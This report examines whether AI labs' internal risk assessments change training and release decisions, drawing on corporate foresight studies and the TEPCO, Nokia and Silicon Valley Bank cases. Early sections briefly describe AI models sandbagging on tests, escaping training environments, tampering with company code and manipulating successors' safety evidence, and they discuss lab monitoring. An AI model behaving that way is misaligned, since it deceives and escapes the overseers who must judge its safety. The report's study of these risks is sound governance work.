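# Why risk assessments inside AI companies succeed or fail at changing decisions

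## What is an in-house risk assessment, and what counts as changing a decision?

An in-house risk assessment is a company's own judgement of the harm one of its products could do, made to inform a decision about that product. Most of this work in AI happens at frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. Before a frontier lab trains a model further, uses it in-house or releases it, some of its staff test the model and judge how dangerous it is. Those people and their procedures are the lab's risk function, whether or not they form one team.

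A risk assessment can be accurate without changing a decision. The lab may learn that a model is dangerous and release it anyway, or staff may write a careful and correct assessment of a model that management decided months earlier to release. Whether an assessment is accurate is therefore a separate question from whether the company would have acted differently without it. The labs' terms mostly concern accuracy, but the rest of this report is hard to follow without them.

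### The vocabulary

An in-house risk assessment draws on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons, for example, cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and check among other things whether the model can solve problems in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides evaluations into automated tests, for which the company sets a warning score in advance, and slower "deep dives" that may involve human experts or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because at this stage they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it.

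A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a lab's policy calls for stronger protection. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them with nobody guiding each step, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. The protection itself consists of safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the risk from a model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, lists filtering the training data, further training after that, monitoring, and control over who gets access. It adds evaluation before release as a fifth, because the results inform the conditions of release. (That one protects nobody, of course, unless someone reads the results and does something.)

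A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's September 2023 framework set capability levels, named the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks.

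AI companies publish the results of their risk assessments in system cards and risk reports. A system card comes out with a model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Risk reports come out periodically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months, covering all the company's released models and some that only its staff use. Each report must explain how much risk remains after the safeguards and whether the benefits justify that risk. The assessment behind either document is a judgement that somebody inside the company makes before publication, perhaps weeks earlier.

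### Training, internal use and release

A lab decides whether to train a model further, whether to let its own staff and systems use it (internal deployment), and whether to release it. An assessment can be relevant to only one of these decisions.

The dangers differ from stage to stage. A model that outsiders cannot use will not help a stranger build a weapon, but it might break out of its training environment or tamper with the company's code. Anthropic worries in particular about models used heavily inside AI companies, which could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, gives each stage its own protections: sealed-off computing environments during research, tests of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) and close monitoring once staff use it,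 and defences against misuse at scale once the public uses it.

Most of the attention used to go to a model's release, but the emphasis has since moved towards development. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misuse before the company releases a model rated High, and suitable security while it develops one. It requires the fuller set of safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

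A system card published on launch day comes too late to influence the decision to train the model. A lab that holds back a release may still have its own staff and automated agents using the model every day, so "the lab held the model" is unclear unless the writer specifies what the lab held it back from.

### The chain from detection to checking

For an assessment to work, six things have to happen: somebody detects the danger, somebody judges it serious, word reaches the person who decides, that person acts, the staff carry out the action, and somebody checks afterwards that it worked. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 53% of the time. The 90% figure is invented, but the calculation illustrates why one reliable step doesn't make the whole process reliable.

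Detection fails when tests miss the danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-building instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes another failure, in which testers examine the parts of a system one by one and miss a danger that lies in their combination. A model may also do worse on a test than it could in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. For reasons like these, OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

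Someone then has to decide what the result means. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored by human reviewers. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The raw scores flattened when the stricter one joined, but after correction for differences between reviewers, the agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. Comparing two rounds of safety tests with different graders can mislead in the same way. Labs can also have discretion in interpreting results. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, considering, among other things, how sound the tests were. This is sensible because tests can be bad, but it also leaves room to explain away an unwelcome score.

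A finding can also go to the wrong people or arrive too late. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends that evaluators finish in time to influence the decision and share the results with the people who make it. Under Amazon's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the testing team reports any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders review the safeguards before a go/no-go decision. That paper found no clear mention in the framework of anyone whose role is to advise or challenge those leaders.

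Even when an assessment's findings reach the decision-maker intact, that person may go ahead against the advice, which is called an override. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts accurate results that lose out to other priorities among the ways evaluation fails. An override need not be a mistake, since a chief executive may be weighing benefits that the risk staff were not asked to consider, but it does mean that the assessment did not change the decision.

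A decision can fail just as easily when the company carries it out. Leaders may order a safeguard that covers less than they suppose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not extended it to every training run and every use of a model with tools. Sometimes the obstacle is a shortage of engineers. Zhang and Esposito suggest checking whether findings are piling up waiting for repair. If they are, the firm has too few people to fix them, and more testing will not help much.

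Finally, a good decision can become outdated. Within about five weeks, uncertainty about the interviewing agent's reliability grew as large as the biggest change seen from a software update, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on a few sudden jumps. Later checks are supposed to catch this. Anthropic has committed to use each risk report to review decisions to use certain models in-house since the previous report, as well as notable cases where its practice departed from that report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for a new assessment of models under EU law if the company has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Both checks depend on someone noticing the departure, so the problem of detection comes up again at this stage.

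### What a changed decision is

An assessment changes a decision when the company does something it would not have done without the assessment. What it would have done can differ from what it had announced. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in March, but conducts a safety review and launches in May. If a chip shortage would have delayed the launch until May anyway, the review did not change the decision. An assessment can also change a decision without delaying the launch, for example if the risk staff persuade the lab to restrict who can use the model.

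So the change can take several forms, and most of them are less dramatic than a cancelled launch:

- The lab stops. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.
- It delays. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly over early evidence about its Astra model.
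- It narrows access, say to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.
- It adds safeguards. The wider monitoring that OpenAI brought in that summer costs it, by its own estimate, about 20% of the computing power that goes into running the models it watches.
- It alters the training itself, for instance by improving the reward signals so that they discourage unsafe behaviour.

OpenAI's internal advisory group tries to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive steps possible. Counting only cancelled launches will therefore miss most of what such a group achieves. But small changes are the easiest to claim credit for, and a safeguard that the engineers were going to build anyway does not count as a changed decision.

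If the tests come back clean and the lab releases the model as planned, the assessment did not change the decision. It may still have mattered, if a bad result would have stopped the launch. Zhang and Esposito model a firm that evaluates an AI agent and repairs it. They prove that if the repairs cannot depend on what the evaluation reveals, because the firm has no capacity for repair or has fixed the schedule in advance, the evaluation is worth exactly minus its cost, however many sessions the reviewers score. More generally, a finding is worthless when the best response is the same under every finding. A lab so cautious that it put its strongest safeguards on every model, whatever the tests showed, would therefore get no more use out of the tests than a reckless one.

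An assessment that justifies a choice already made can look identical to one that informs the choice, with the same tests, tables and conclusion that the risk is acceptable. They differ in what the company would have done with bad results. One remedy is to write that down beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state which outcomes would trigger which actions, such as shipping or not shipping, redesign, or more monitoring. *From More to Better* (2026) likewise says every evaluation should have a clear role in decisions, but reasonably adds that not every test needs to be able to stop a launch. A test that exposes a weakness in debugging may only help the developers fix it, while a rare but damaging failure might be enough to block a release even if average quality improves. A justification still gives employees and auditors something to dispute, even though it didn't cause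 the decision.

This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes what would have happened without the assessment. The interviewing agent improved during its evaluation programme, and support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. Zhang and Esposito decline to credit the programme because the firm had no unevaluated copy of the agent for comparison. A lab that releases a given model once also lacks such a comparison.

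### A worked example

An informative test can change nothing, and a little arithmetic shows how. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose releasing a model is worth +10 if it is safe and −90 if it is unsafe, holding it back is worth 0, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. The expected value of releasing it untested is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. This is more than 0, so without a test the lab releases the model.

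Now add a test that flags 80% of unsafe models and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 40 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 855 | 10 | 865 |

If the lab holds the flagged models and releases the others, the average value per model is (855 × 10 − 10 × 90) / 1,000 = 7.65. The gain over 5, the average from releasing every model, comes entirely from holding the 135 flagged models. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, so releasing one is worth an average of (95 × 10 − 40 × 90) / 135, or about −19.6.

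*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* defines the therapeutic threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer described in 1975, as the probability of disease at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. In this example, the equivalent threshold for release is a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, where the expected gain and the expected loss are both 9. An untested model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, so the company would release it. A flag raises that chance to 30%, so the company would not release it, and the test has changed the decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* concludes that because a test costs something, it makes sense only if its result may change the final decision.

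If the firm instead keeps all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm, with the rest falling on other people, it loses 9 from an unsafe release instead of 90. Releasing a flagged model is then worth (95 × 10 − 40 × 9) / 135 to the firm, or about +4.4, and holding it is still worth 0, so the firm releases it. The firm's tipping point has risen from 10% to about 53%, and no result from this test can raise the probability that a model is unsafe that high. The test is as accurate as before, and the decision-makers still receive its results and read them correctly. But the average value to everyone falls from 7.65 back to 5, minus the cost of the test.

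Several changes would each let the test affect the firm's decision again. The firm would hold flagged models if it bore a little over a quarter of the harm. It would also hold them if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about 4% of safe models, because a flag would then be stronger evidence that a model is unsafe. Or the firm could have an option that gives up less value than holding. Suppose a safeguard lowers the value of a safe model from 10 to 8 and cuts the loss from an unsafe one from 90 to 10. A flagged model is then worth about +5.3 to the firm with the safeguard and +4.4 without it, so the firm adds the safeguard to a model it would not have held. It would not add the safeguard to an untested model, so the test changes what the firm does.

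## Do firms that look ahead systematically act better on what they see?

The firm in the worked example did whatever paid best once it had its test result. Real firms are less orderly, and the people who control budgets may not read a warning for months. Management researchers study this problem as corporate foresight, meaning the practices a company uses to spot changes in its surroundings, work out what they imply and respond. Companies including Siemens, Daimler and Deutsche Telekom have built units for it. These units mostly look for commercial changes, such as a new technology or a shift in what customers want, so they are at best loosely comparable to a frontier lab's risk function. But both have to get busy people to act on something that has not happened yet.

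Companies have practised foresight since the 1950s in the belief that it improves their results. The World Economic Forum (2023), which favours the practice, conceded that researchers had done surprisingly little to test this belief. In the most ambitious test so far, *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (2018), Rohrbeck and Kum surveyed European multinationals in autumn 2008 and looked up how the same firms were performing seven years later.

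### The maturity model

At each firm a manager rated the firm's own practices on a five-point scale. The 35 questions fall into three groups:

- Perceiving (14 items) is about picking up signals of change. The manager says, for instance, whether the firm scans unrelated businesses and whether insights spread quickly through the company.
- Prospecting (9 items) is about working out what the signals mean and what to do about them. The questions cover the firm's methods and its culture, including how often people challenge basic assumptions.
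- Probing (12 items) is about moving from insight to trying something out, through prototypes, research projects or new ventures.

Rohrbeck and Kum average the answers in each group and turn each average into a level. An average below 2 is level 1, one from 2 to below 3 is level 2, one from 3 to below 4 is level 3, and one of 4 or more is level 4. The firm's maturity is the lowest of the three levels, on the principle that the weakest part limits the whole.

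Ten more questions measure how much foresight the firm needs. Four concern the complexity of its environment, such as how many competitors it has and how strongly government decisions affect it. Six concern volatility, such as how well anyone can estimate the speed of technological change. The higher of the two levels sets the firm's need. Rohrbeck and Kum give the example of a carmaker facing the arrival of electric cars. It has few rivals and can easily name them, so its complexity is level 1. But its volatility is level 4, so its need is also level 4.

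Comparing maturity with need puts each firm in one of four states:

| State | Maturity compared with need |
|---|---|
| Vigilant | Equal |
| Neurotic | Higher |
| Vulnerable | One level lower |
| In danger | Two or more levels lower |

A firm might average 4.2 for perceiving, 3.4 for prospecting and 1.8 for probing. Its levels would be 4, 3 and 1, and its maturity would be the lowest of these, 1. If its need is 3, it is classed as "in danger", even though its perceiving score is close to the highest the questionnaire can record. If the researchers had used the mean of the three averages, the same firm would have scored 3.1, reached level 3 and counted as vigilant. The classification therefore depends heavily on the minimum rule, which Rohrbeck and Kum took from other maturity models without testing it against the mean.

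The probing score also measures less than its name suggests. Its 12 questions cover whether foresight work is continuous, who starts it, whether staff have incentives to scan for change, and whether the work is linked to strategy, research, marketing and other functions. None covers whether the firm ever ran an experiment or dropped a plan because of something it had foreseen, so a firm could score well and still ignore every warning.

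### What had happened by 2015

In 2008, 36% of the 83 firms were vigilant, 16% were neurotic, and 48% were vulnerable or in danger. About 62% of the firms needed foresight at level 3 or 4, but only 29% had it.

Seven years later, the vigilant firms were doing best. Rohrbeck (2018) gave each group's figures in lecture slides. Profitability here means earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

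| State in 2008 | Profitability in 2015 | Growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | 10% | −6% |
| All firms | 12% | 25% |

Rohrbeck and Kum also ranked firms within their own industries, so that a mediocre firm in a profitable industry would not look like a success. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the most profitable fifth and 24% of the least profitable fifth. Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of the vigilant firms moved up a performance group and only one moved down, while 9% of the other firms moved up.

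In 2008, the best-performing firms were less well prepared than the worst. Rohrbeck and Kum suspect that successful firms saw no reason to prepare, while firms in trouble did. This result is a good answer to the objection that well-run firms have both good foresight and good profits, without the one causing the other. If that were so, the two should already have gone together in 2008.

The researchers then used interviews and public sources to look for a mechanism. A healthcare company with a foresight unit that fed into strategic decisions had risen from the bottom group to the top. An aircraft manufacturer that had gathered insights but never systematically built them into its decisions stayed at the bottom, and its foresight work had produced nothing tangible beyond documents. Rohrbeck and Kum chose these cases because they followed the predicted pattern, so they were almost certain to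 fit the theory.

### How much weight the study can bear

Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms, of which 135 took part and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. Of those 83, 70 had profit data and 42 had market values. Firms that collapsed or were sold before 2015 would tend to drop out. It is hard to know which way their absence biases the result, but if they were badly prepared, the study understates the value of foresight.

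Some of the comparisons rest on very few companies. In the analysis of which firms moved up or down, one firm made up 5% of the vigilant group, so that group had about 20 members. The market-value figures must rest on even fewer. If at least a quarter of the 42 listed firms were vulnerable, the overall average of 25% is possible only if about ten or fewer were vigilant.

The samples are small enough for chance to matter, and Rohrbeck and Kum ran no statistical test. They called any difference above 15% significant, citing the custom of other descriptive studies. In a group of 20, that is three firms. The paper gives only percentages for the top and bottom performers, but they would fit 10 vigilant firms out of 16 at the top and 4 out of 17 at the bottom. If those guessed counts are right, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if preparedness made no difference.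 With counts of 9 and 5, the probability would be 17%. The headline result might well be real, but different outcomes at a couple of firms could undo it.

The odd result for 2008 also creates a problem for the later ones. Since vigilant firms were more common among the poor performers that year, they had more room to rise, and unusually bad results tend to drift back towards the average anyway. Some of the upward movement may therefore owe nothing to foresight. (Drifting back to the average does not explain why vigilant firms ended up above it, though.)

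Managers rated their own departments and may have flattered them, which makes the scores a poor guide to what the firms really did. But flattery alone would not explain why the scores predicted profits seven years later. Rohrbeck also has a commercial interest in the model, because the consultancy that bears his name, Rohrbeck Heger, assesses clients' preparedness with a maturity model of this kind.

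Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-year comparison. A timeline of Rohrbeck's research programme in All Things Innovation's *Institutionalizing Strategic Foresight* (2025) lists later surveys of 200 and more than 300 firms, but only one study that followed firms over time. The survey of 200 found 25% of them vigilant. That figure describes how prepared firms are but doesn't show whether being prepared helps them.

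Other researchers have mostly studied different questions. *Corporate foresight* (Marinković, Al-Tabbaa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 73 empirical articles, only 10 of them purely quantitative, and found that articles tended to indicate better performance "vaguely". The case studies broadly agree that foresight achieves more when it feeds directly into strategic decisions and senior managers back it. *Corporate foresight for the benefit of corporates' innovation climate* (Wach, Schwarz and von Held, 2025) surveyed 147 managers and found that strong perceiving and prospecting were associated with a better climate for innovation, which is not the same as better decisions. *The Impact of Strategic Foresight on Innovation* (Linares-Barbero and De La Vega, 2025) still called the research on that subject inconsistent.

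### Do scenarios change anyone's mind?

Profits seven years later are only indirect evidence about any particular decision. In *Foresight, cognition, and long-term performance*, Vecchiato, Favato and colleagues (2020) argue that foresight is useful mainly because it changes what managers believe, whether or not it predicts the future correctly. Experimenters can test more directly whether foresight changes managers' beliefs.

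*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) tested whether scenarios, which are detailed accounts of different ways the future might go, change experts' judgment of investments. The researchers ran one-day workshops for three American agencies planning freight transport over the next 30 years. A few days before each workshop, the invited experts said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to a scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, each group studied its own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone saw the other scenarios and votes. The experts answered the original questions again after each half of the day.

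By the end, 189 of 343 judgements (55.1%) had changed at a state transport department, and 198 of 285 (69.5%) had changed at an ocean port. Average confidence hardly changed; at the port it went from 0.811 to 0.814, where 1 is certainty.

Those percentages make the shifts look larger than they were, because they count a judgement (one expert's view of one investment) if either the recommendation or the expert's confidence in it changed. The 55.1% includes cases where an expert still said yes but felt slightly less sure. At the transport department, yes votes fell from 274 to 249, a net shift of about 7% of all judgements, although switches in opposite directions cancel out in that figure.

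There was also no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone in the room, so nobody can say how much of either figure is due to the scenarios. People who answer the same questionnaire twice within a week will change some of their answers anyway. The port's version had seven levels of confidence instead of four, which left more room for small changes and may partly explain its higher percentage.

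The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the morning session at the port, 47% of all changed judgements had become more favourable to the investment and 53% less favourable. For investments that the group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable. For those it had found wasteful, 69% were unfavourable. Careless re-answering would not produce that pattern. The comparison is slightly circular, since each expert's own vote helped decide what counted as useful, but it suggests that the experts took in what their scenario implied.

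In the third workshop, at a federal agency, participants chose between committing to specific projects and keeping options open. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while support for the two most flexible options rose from about 20% to 34%.

Experts who started out most confident changed their judgements least often. In the first two workshops, about 36% of their judgements changed after the morning session, while at the transport department nearly 70% of the less confident judgements did. Part of this difference is an artefact, because someone already at the top of the scale cannot become more certain.

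### What executives do with foresight

The freight experts gave advice that other people would have to carry out, but surveys of executives give a rough idea of how companies themselves use foresight. *Why companies must change their approach to corporate foresight* (Schwarz and Kleine, 2025) reports on 400 senior executives at some of the world's largest firms. Of these firms, 81% use foresight to set goals, but only 43% use it for adaptive, long-term strategic planning and 40% for exploratory events. Just 1.2% plan more than ten years ahead. Schwarz and Kleine see a significant gap between insight and action.

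The data may be older than the article. *Value Contribution of Strategic Foresight Methods for Market-Related Corporate Decisions*, from NIM, their partner institute in Nuremberg, describes what appears to be the same survey and dates it to December 2022. The survey covered finance, cars, retail and food, so it included no AI labs. More importantly, the answers show what executives say foresight is for, and a company could use foresight in every long-term plan and still disregard an unwelcome finding.

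*By using strategic foresight, leaders are staying focused on opportunity* (Schwarz and Wach, 2023), an earlier report on the joint survey, is more worrying for anyone hoping to learn about safety. Executives chose from 14 possible benefits of foresight, and anticipating global risks and disruptions did not make the top ten. They valued foresight for finding competitors, partners and opportunities, so even a company that acts promptly on its foresight may have little practice in acting on bad news.

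Researchers disagree about whether written reports influence anyone. In *Strategic foresight*, Schwarz and Wach (2024) say they probably don't, and describe them as a way of saying "Hey, we have done some work". They recommend workshops that involve the decision-makers. Executives seem to prefer reports. Buder's *The Value of Foresight in a VUCA world* describes a spring 2020 survey of 400 executives, in which 54% considered trend reports helpful for strategic decisions, 33% scenario reports, and only 20% workshops. But a format can be popular because it takes little effort to read, and neither study compared the decisions that followed reports with those that followed workshops.

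### What carries over to AI labs

For a lab, the maturity model is useful mainly as a warning against averaging scores. High marks for testing and analysis could hide the lack of a dependable way to get the results to the person who approves a launch. The minimum rule also implies that better tests achieve nothing until results reach that person more reliably. That is probably too strong, since clearer evidence is harder to dismiss, but it is reasonable to check how results reach the approver before hiring more testers.

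The model's measure of need fits labs badly. Its questions cover competitors, financial markets and the predictability of technology, but not how much harm the firm's products could do. A lab with few rivals in a calm market would have a low need for foresight even if its AI could help someone build a biological weapon. But a frontier lab would surely score 4 for volatility. Maturity also stops at 4, so it could never exceed that score, and the lab could never count as neurotic, however much effort it wasted on the wrong assessments.

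Measuring success by profit is a bigger problem. In the worked example, a firm that bore only a tenth of the harm did best for itself by releasing a model that its own test had flagged. Rohrbeck and Kum's method would count that firm as a success, at least until the harm reduced its own profits. If their result holds, it shows that firms with good foresight are better at pursuing their own interests, but not what they do when heeding a warning costs them money and mostly protects other people. Banks' risk departments are a closer comparison because they sometimes have to stop profitable business.

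The freight workshops are closer to a lab's situation in one way, because the experts were judging specific, expensive commitments that are hard to reverse. The move towards flexible options is encouraging, since a lab also has intermediate options, such as narrower access. It would make sense to run this kind of exercise before executives have settled on a launch and become sure of it. The freight experts had no launch date to meet and did not have to answer for their advice, yet the most confident of them usually did not change their judgments.

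## Why have firms that saw a threat failed to act on it?

The aircraft manufacturer in Rohrbeck and Kum's study gathered insights about the future but produced only documents from them. The study gives little detail about what happened inside the firm. Courts, official inquiries and academic researchers have looked much more closely at a few other companies that knew about a danger and did little about it. In each of the five cases below, somebody inside the firm understood the danger well, but the process failed somewhere between that person and a decision.

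### TEPCO asked for more research

In July 2002 a Japanese government committee of earthquake experts published an assessment of the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast. The committee put the chance of a large earthquake and tsunami somewhere along the trench at about 20% within 30 years, and thought it could happen at any point, including off Fukushima. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on that coast. The plant's main buildings, which housed the emergency generators, stood 10 metres above sea level.

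In 2006 the nuclear regulator told plant owners to recheck their sites, and TEPCO had an affiliate calculate how the earthquake the committee had described would affect the plant. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the affiliate reported around April 2008 that the tsunami would reach 15.707 metres on the south-east side of the site and that the water beside one reactor building would be about 2.6 metres deep.

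TEPCO's engineers looked at possible defences, including a seawall that would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided that the company would first ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the committee's assessment. TEPCO built no wall in the meantime. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the site up to 5.5 metres deep and knocked out the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

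Asking for more research is a reasonable response to a doubtful estimate, but the plant kept running without extra protection while the research went on. Because it would keep running until someone decided otherwise, all the burden of proof fell on the people giving the warning. *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, adds that employees had asked for protective measures and that the executives postponed these measures even though the company's Executive Committee had approved them. A TEPCO spokesman quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* called the calculation a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models", but the Supreme Court later described it as a reasonable estimate made in response to the regulator's instruction.

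Japanese judges have disagreed about whether the estimate was firm enough to require action. In July 2022, in a shareholder lawsuit, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen. The judges found "a considerable scientific reliability" in the committee's assessment, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), and held that a nuclear operator must guard against even a remote possibility of an accident. The Tokyo High Court reversed that ruling in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the higher court thought the assessment deserved respect but did not give the executives enough reason to start construction quickly.

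Three former executives also faced criminal charges. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, doubting that the assessment was objectively reliable, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in March 2025, after one of the three had died. A news report on Todaii, a site for Japanese learners, quotes the Supreme Court as finding that the assessment would not have made the executives aware of a realistic possibility of a giant tsunami. The legal scholar Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, considers the decision a predictable result of earlier Japanese negligence law.

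So the most recent rulings favour the executives. TEPCO still has to compensate people who fled, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the law on nuclear damage makes the company pay whether or not it was negligent. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports a recent example.

However, the rulings do not show that waiting was wise. A wall begun in the summer of 2008 would not have been ready by March 2011, so the criminal courts were in effect asking whether the evidence was strong enough to require TEPCO to shut the plant down. Fitting watertight doors or moving a generator uphill would require much less evidence. Much of the disagreement about whether the estimate was "firm enough" arises because people have different actions in mind.

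### Nokia's managers hid the delays

At Nokia, which sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, top managers knew about the threat but had a false picture of how well the company was responding to it. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts. Staff in senior strategic positions had good specifications for Apple's iPhone about a year before its launch. When a middle manager pointed out that Nokia had no touch screens in development, the chief executive forwarded the message to his subordinates, writing "Please take action on this." A colleague remembered the chief executive raising the subject in every meeting of the executive group.

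The middle managers who had to produce the new phones and software then promised dates they did not believe in. Many were afraid of their superiors. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, was known for shouting at people, and managers who admitted problems worried they would lose their jobs or their projects. One described moving the data points on a chart, on his supervisor's orders, before the supervisor showed it to executives. Managers in another unit kept quiet about a delay because they expected a different unit to report its own delay first. A software manager who would not promise what the executives wanted lost some of his responsibilities to people who would.

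One top manager recalled that the phones came out a year or two late, but people always talked about them as if they were a month or two away. As a result, nobody began improvements that would have taken six months.

The executives had little chance of noticing, because none of them was a software expert. Vuori and Huy note in a footnote that Steve Jobs also frightened his staff at Apple, but knew the iPhone so well that they could hardly mislead him about it. If that is right, fear does the most harm when the boss cannot check what people tell him. This is only one comparison, though, and it relies on published accounts of Apple rather than interviews there.

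The interviews began in late 2012, when the company had clearly lost, so the interviewees had an obvious reason to blame their bosses. Vuori and Huy did find some evidence from before the collapse, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 in which two employees mentioned their colleagues' fear, and a 2007 newspaper headline that linked fear to employees joining unions. They also sent their findings to 331 former managers and invited them to disagree. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points, but almost 300 did not reply.

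*The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues, 2021) argues instead that particular choices about technology and organisation were enough to cause Nokia's failure, even without fear or hubris. The University of Jyväskylä's summary of the research, *Nokia ran out of time and patience*, blames constant change and competition within the company. Both explanations could be true. One of Vuori and Huy's interviewees had to reapply for his job during a reorganisation and no longer knew whether he worked at Nokia, which would make most people careful about what they told their superiors.

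Nokia could face bad news. Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers’ Emotions During Strategy Making*, studied how it moved from phones to telecoms networks between 2007 and 2013, and found that other groups in the organisation helped top managers contain their first emotional reactions to unwelcome options.

### Silicon Valley Bank changed its model

Silicon Valley Bank's managers could see the danger in their own risk models, and twice in 2022 they changed the models' assumptions. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this risk using the economic value of equity, which is today's value of what the bank owns minus what it owes. The managers calculated how far that figure would fall if rates rose and compared the result with a limit. The bank had broken its limits on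 and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the bank's failure.

In April 2022 the managers dealt with the breach by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. For example, suppose a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 90, so its equity is 10. If rates rise by one percentage point, assets with an average life of four years lose about 4 in value. The burden of deposits with an average life of two years falls by about 1.8, because the bank keeps paying the old, lower rate on them. Equity therefore falls by 2.2, or 22%. If the managers now assume that the deposits will stay for three years, the relief on deposits rises to 2.7 and equity falls by only 1.3, or 13%. If the bank's limit is 15%, the new assumption brings it back within the limit without any change to the bonds it owns.

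The real change was based on a consultant's study of deposits and some in-house analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* calls the change poorly supported, partly because so many of the deposits were recent. Between March and July the bank also removed the hedges that protected its income against rising rates. Its managers were more worried about how falling rates would affect profits.

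In the summer of 2022, the bank also began to fail a test of whether it could survive a month of heavy withdrawals. By the end of August the shortfall was about $18 billion. In October the managers changed two sets of assumptions in the test, which lowered the amount the bank needed by about $13 billion. They also borrowed more and tried to arrange new sources of funding. The Federal Reserve could not establish what they intended by changing the assumptions.

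All firms that use models have to revise them occasionally, but the bank made its changes while it was breaking its limits or failing its test, and they made the results look better, which is a good reason for suspicion. A firm could easily keep reporting the result under the old assumptions alongside the new one for a year or so, so that the people above the modellers could see how much of an improvement came from a real reduction in risk.

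At Silicon Valley Bank, the board's risk committee heard that the bank had broken its limits on interest-rate risk, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, and the search for a successor lasted until December. The bank's financial risk group worked alongside the business more than it challenged it. Internal auditors had reported faults in the interest-rate models as early as December 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. Risk staff at Credit Suisse were in a similar position. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk.

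On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank the day after that.

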